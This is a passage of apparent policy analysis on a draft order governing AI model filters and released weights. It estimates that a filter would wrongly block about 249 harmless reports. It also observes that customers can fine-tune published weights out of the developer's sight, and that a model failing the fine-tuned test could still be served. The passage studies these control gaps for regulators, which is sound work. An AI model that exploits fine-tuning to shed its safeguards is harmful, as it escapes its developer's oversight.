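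The filter would also hinder the customer by blocking harmless reports. If it catches 98 percent of the restricted reports but only 44 percent of the reports it flags are restricted, it will block about 445 reports, of which about 249 will be harmless. The customer needs either a quick human review or approval as a laboratory that may use the material. Paragraph 2 should require an approved laboratory to keep its version of the model within the laboratory.

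If the Company has published the weights, the customer can fine-tune the model on its own computers and the Company may never know. A customer that substantially changes a model and offers it to the public may become responsible for its own training-data summary under European or Californian law, but a summary would not prevent the training. The order's only protection against this is the test in paragraph 6, in which the testers fine-tune the model before its release. If a model fails that version of the test but passes the ordinary one, the developer could still offer it from its own servers.
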